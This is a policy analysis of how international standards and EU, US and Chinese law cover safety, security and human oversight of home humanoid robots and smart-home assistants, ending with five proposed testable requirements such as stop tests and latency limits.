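ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work among the public, and the edition in force dates from 2014. Ingold (2026) says in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that an update appeared in 2025, but in June 2026 ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

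The ISO draft of 2024 covers service robots at home and at work that travel at up to 20 km/h. It excludes toys, as well as the cleaning robots and mowers that have their own standards. It still covers a humanoid that vacuums among other chores, because a robot needs only one use within the scope to be included.

Many of its clauses apply to the dangers of a humanoid carrying laundry downstairs, including those on stopping, unexpected restarts, power failure and instability under a load. Others cover disconnection and the use of one device to command several robots. One clause covers autonomous decisions, but no heading mentions machine learning, updates after sale or remote workers.

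The draft bases the required reliability of a safety function on how severe the injury could be, how likely the danger is and whether the person could avoid it. Avoidance depends largely on the time budget, so a fast arm needs a more reliable control system than a slow one. To express reliability, the draft builds on ISO 13849, a machine-safety standard that grades control systems from a to e. At grade d, a safety function may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. If 10,000 robots were right at that limit and each worked three hours a day, the first failure would take on average

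1,000,000 / (10,000 × 3) ≈ 33 days

Most such failures would hurt nobody, because nobody would need the stop function at that moment. But the calculation includes faults such as a broken relay, not errors such as an AI model mistaking a toddler for a cushion, so a certificate for the emergency stop is no evidence that the robot will recognise a toddler.

A walking robot also has to keep its balance. ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, covers robots that fall over without power, but only industrial ones. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, from February 2026, reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the American trade association A3, says the experts are trying not to overlap with ISO 13482. Home humanoids could therefore go on sale years before any standard deals specifically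 with how they fall.

A broader ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a working draft in April 2026. It would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, and its scope describes service robots as machines for people of any age or ability.

In North America, the nearest equivalent is UL 3300. The safety-testing company UL (2020) published the first version, which covers how robots move, whether they cause fires or shocks, what happens when people tamper with them, and who uses them and where. *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) reports that two staff members of the US consumer-safety regulator attended meetings where a task group sorted a list of robots by whether the standard should cover them.

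The current edition of UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), covers commercial robots that can keep operating without help from a trained person. Tau's rented cleaning robots may not fit that description because they depend on technicians in headsets. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* reports that the US workplace-safety agency has recognised UL 3300 for product certification since 31 December 2025. The standard is still voluntary for home robots.

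### Security rules for connected devices

ETSI EN 303 645 is the European security standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet, from cameras to smart-home hubs. It covers matters such as passwords, updates and stored data. It also recommends that devices keep working locally when the network fails and reconnect in an orderly way afterwards, both of which would help with supervision. Orderly reconnection could reduce the surge of requests from stranded robots when power returns to a neighbourhood. But the standard is voluntary, and even a maker that follows it can treat these two recommendations as optional.

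The UK has turned the standard's first three topics into law. Since 29 April 2024, makers of consumer connected products have had to avoid universal or easily guessed passwords, explain how to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates. A robot vacuum can meet all three requirements even if people can stop it only through the app.

The US chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved in 2024. UL Solutions, the lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating the company's ties to China. Its withdrawal left no one to run the scheme, and the label had not yet appeared in shops.

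The EU has gone furthest in regulating connected products. Wireless products that connect to the internet have had to meet basic security requirements since August 2025, and the Cyber Resilience Act's broader requirements begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ensure their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, make the default settings secure and normally supply security updates for at least five years. The act also covers a maker's servers when the product depends on them, which is where the fault in DJI's vacuums was.

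The act lists home assistants as "important" products, along with smart locks and security cameras. Their makers need an outside assessment unless they apply recognised standards in full. The assessment concerns security, so an assistant that misunderstands its owner and unlocks the wrong door may still meet every requirement, since no unauthorised person was involved.

### Machinery law and its supervisor

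The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to a law on supervising robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French workplace-risk body, says the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 directive applies.

Under the new regulation, a machine generally needs an emergency stop, unless one would not reduce the risk. Losing power or the network connection must not make the machine dangerous. If the machine's behaviour changes as it learns, the control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker must also enable the machine to record safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

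The regulation also describes a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, this person must receive an accurate view of the machine's operation and alerts about danger. They must be able to stop it remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive. The drafters were probably thinking of tractors and construction vehicles. Read literally, the rule would also stop a home robot from running whenever its supervisory function was off, though makers could argue that "where relevant" exempts their robots.

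The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi, if they fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment. A humanoid that folds laundry also uses Wi-Fi and does housework, so its maker could claim the same exclusion, although an authority might reply that a walking machine with hands is not an ordinary appliance. If the exclusion applied, the robot would come under radio-equipment law, which normally lets makers assess safety themselves and does not require a supervisor. Official guidance on home humanoids could settle the question before many of them are on sale.

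### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
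- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

This covers understanding, sight and power, but not time, the fourth condition for real supervision. A maker might install a stop button that nobody could reach before the robot's hand hit a child, although the word "effectively" would give an authority grounds to object. Making people aware of overreliance is also a weak remedy. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts, and reminding them that people tend to approve too readily might have changed little.

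Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a listed EU product law requires an outside assessment of the product. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or emotion recognition. A home assistant that controls the lamps and heating normally meets neither test.

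In June 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid companion robot. UBTech says the robot's language model can recognise over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,361 pre-orders. If UBTech sold the U1 in the EU and it inferred emotions from faces or voices, that use would probably make it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would then apply more clearly to the U1 than to a household robot that carries a kettle near a toddler.

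### How the 2026 amendments changed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements and moved machinery to a different part of the Act. As a result, no AI-specific rule on oversight will apply to home humanoid robots for a long time.

| Date | What starts in the EU |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
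| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for systems in other listed products, such as toys, and matching requirements for machinery |

Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and several other articles and provide the same level of protection. In its summary, EUROGIP describes this as reorganising the duties, but says the result will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, robots that count as machinery must meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

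The list of articles to carry over includes those on design, quality management, logs and incident reports, but omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A maker that runs a remote-help centre would therefore have to build a robot that a person can oversee, but might not have to staff the centre with people able to oversee it.

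The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation or convenience is not enough, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a narrower test. But a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of a laundry robot could call its planner a convenience, and an authority could respond that a planner failure would be dangerous when the robot is holding a hot iron. The authority has the better case, since the second test depends on what a failure could do, regardless of the component's stated purpose.

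A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A companion robot that reached the EU market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14. Home robots receive frequent software updates, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant changes.

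### The United States and China

The US has no mandatory federal standard for AI-enabled consumer robots, according to Ingold, although people can already buy robots such as Unitree's R1 humanoid, which costs $4,900. Existing product rules assume that a device stays much the same after it leaves the factory, which isn't true of a robot that learns or receives a new model every month.

Ingold proposes four tiers of requirements. Smart speakers would be in the lowest, vacuums and delivery robots in the second, and home robots with working arms in the third. Humanoids that care for children, patients or older people would face the strictest rules. The tiers are sensible, but the last one depends on the household as much as on the robot, because a laundry robot could become a care robot when an older relative moves in. Ingold also suggests assessing robots before sale and approving in advance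 which kinds of update a maker may install, as US regulators do for some medical software. He concedes that assessments would cost money and that new federal rules are unlikely soon.

In March 2026, Senator Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on the remote workers who help driverless vehicles (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). It would cover where they work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report. The plan applies to vehicles on roads, so it would not protect a family whose robot depends on a remote worker.

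China is preparing standards faster than most countries. Early in 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid-robot standards that includes safety and ethics. The framework lists the standards the industry needs but doesn't set a test that robots must pass. In July, soon after the U1's launch, two industry bodies issued an initiative on companion humanoids, urging companies to practise "technology for good". According to China Daily, UBTech has begun applying the initiative's principles and insists that the robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Such initiatives are voluntary, and a principle about ethical boundaries doesn't specify what an inspector should measure.

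### A humanoid and a home assistant under EU rules

The table shows how the EU rules apply to a humanoid such as NEO and to a language-model assistant that controls locks and heating. It includes rules due to take effect by August 2028 and assumes that the humanoid counts as machinery. "Covered" means a binding rule deals with most of the task, and "partly" means a rule deals with only some of it or is voluntary.

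| Task of supervision | Home humanoid | Home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Partly: it must stay within its defined task and space, but the household need not be able to set them | Partly: security rules keep outsiders from changing settings, but don't deal with faulty automation rules |
| Approving actions | Missing: no list of actions that need approval and no test of the prompts | Missing, for the same reasons |
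| Watching | Partly: information and alerts for a supervisor, "where relevant" | Missing |
| Helping from a distance | Partly: remote stopping, but no rule on workers' training, numbers or delays | Missing, though few assistants need it |
| Stopping | Covered: emergency stop, and safe behaviour when power or connection fails | Partly: a voluntary standard recommends local operation in an outage |
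| Using software to watch | Partly: outside assessment of some learned safety functions | Missing |
| Protecting the household | Partly: security and data-protection law, but no controls for residents without the app | Partly, for the same reasons |
| Keeping records | Partly: a year of safety-related decisions, mainly for authorities | Partly: users can obtain data from the device, but not necessarily the reason for an action |

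If the humanoid is classed as a household appliance instead, most of its entries get worse. In the US, it would fall mainly under voluntary standards and the general law against hazardous products.

Laws cover smart-home assistants poorly because lawmakers have treated them as a security problem. Nobody has to test whether an assistant that writes a heating rule includes the instruction to turn the heating off, or whether its owner can understand a request to unlock the door. Makers could reasonably object to a legal test for every lamp, but the law should require one for locks, ovens and winter heating.

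### Five possible requirements

**Tested stopping and disconnection.** An inspector can directly measure how a robot stops and what it does when the network fails. If it stops successfully 300 times in a row, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 100 fails. At five minutes each, those tests take 25 hours. Makers may tune their robots to a fixed test, as carmakers have done with emissions, so inspectors should vary the room and the load. The next update can also make a test result out of date. Even so, this is the easiest requirement to justify, because it costs little and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

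If makers had to disclose how often remote workers intervene, buyers and authorities could see how much of a robot's apparent independence comes from those workers. The driverless-vehicle companies that Markey questioned wouldn't disclose their rates, but a better objection than the ones they gave is that the rate alone can mislead. Suppose one robot needs six minutes of help an hour and completes 95% of its chores, while another needs two minutes and completes 70%. The second looks more independent, but it may be giving up on chores instead of requesting help. A law that required makers to publish only the rate would reward that, so they should also report unfinished chores and near misses.

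**Staffing for surges.** The San Francisco power cut showed what happens when thousands of machines depend on a small staff. But a fixed number of workers per robot would penalise makers whose robots seldom need help, and full cover is expensive. Suppose a third of 10,000 robots ask for three minutes of help in the same hour. The maker needs

3,333 × 3/60 ≈ 167 workers

If 28 workers are normally enough, keeping another 139 on standby day and night at €20 an hour costs about €200 per robot per month. If only 5% of the requests are urgent and the other robots can wait safely, about eight workers can handle the urgent requests. A law should therefore first require that robots can wait safely, and then require enough staff for the remaining emergencies.

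**Latency limits.** Delay makes direct remote control more dangerous, and a maker can measure it easily. A single limit, however, would treat a robot that creeps like one that strides, and human reaction time often matters more. Suppose a robot may travel no more than 0.3 metres before the stop command arrives, and its remote worker needs one second to react. With a total signal delay of 0.5 seconds, its top speed is

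0.3 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.20 metres per second

Cutting the delay to 0.2 seconds raises this only to 0.25. A rule that ties permitted speed to measured delay would be better than a universal limit in milliseconds. It should cover the slowest messages as well as the average, because a worker is most likely to need the stop button when something has already gone wrong.

**Measured success of human intervention.** If a maker relies on a person to prevent a hazard, it should show how often ordinary people succeed. It could measure this by staging harmless failures in front of busy adults. To estimate the success rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs about

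1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 staged failures

Each session would include only one failure, so that people don't learn to expect them. At $50 each, payments to participants would total $19,200, which is less than the price of one NEO, though staff and premises would cost more. A short session can't reproduce six months of a robot behaving well, so the results will probably be too optimistic. A poor result would still be useful, because if only 40% of people succeed when they know they are in a study, the maker can't claim that supervision makes the robot safe.

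Lawmakers could introduce the stopping and human-intervention tests first. Together, they would show whether the robot can stop and whether people can use the control in time. The other three tests depend more on how a company organises its remote help, and a robot that works entirely by itself may not need them.

### Would early rules fix the wrong design?

Companies object that nobody yet knows what a good home robot looks like, so a rule written for today's machines could force later ones into a worse design. For example, a law that required every emergency stop to cut the power immediately would suit robot vacuums but make walking humanoids fall. A law that required a certain number of remote workers could likewise stay in force after they were no longer needed.

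The EU's experience gives the objection some support. It postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and says the delay in standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from the IoT M2M Council, a trade body for connected devices, describes mature standards as a condition for enforcing rules on changing systems.

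The objection is strong against rules that prescribe parts but much weaker against rules that prescribe results, such as "the robot must stop without falling on anyone". A maker can meet that rule with a heavy wheeled base, a robot that sits down or a design not yet invented. The group writing ISO 25785-1 has already taken this approach. Its members couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in arms, legs and wheels, so they defined the standard's scope by whether a robot needs power to stay upright. ISO also reviews its standards at least every five years, and lawmakers could set a similar deadline for their own rules.

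Delaying rules can also lock in the wrong design. Under the EU's exemption for older models, a company that starts selling a design before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards. If a significant change would make the new requirements apply, the company has a reason not to improve the design. A late rule may therefore exempt the earliest and least tested machines. Families will also keep a $20,000 robot for years, and a software update can't give it a heavier base or a stop button that a grandparent can reach.
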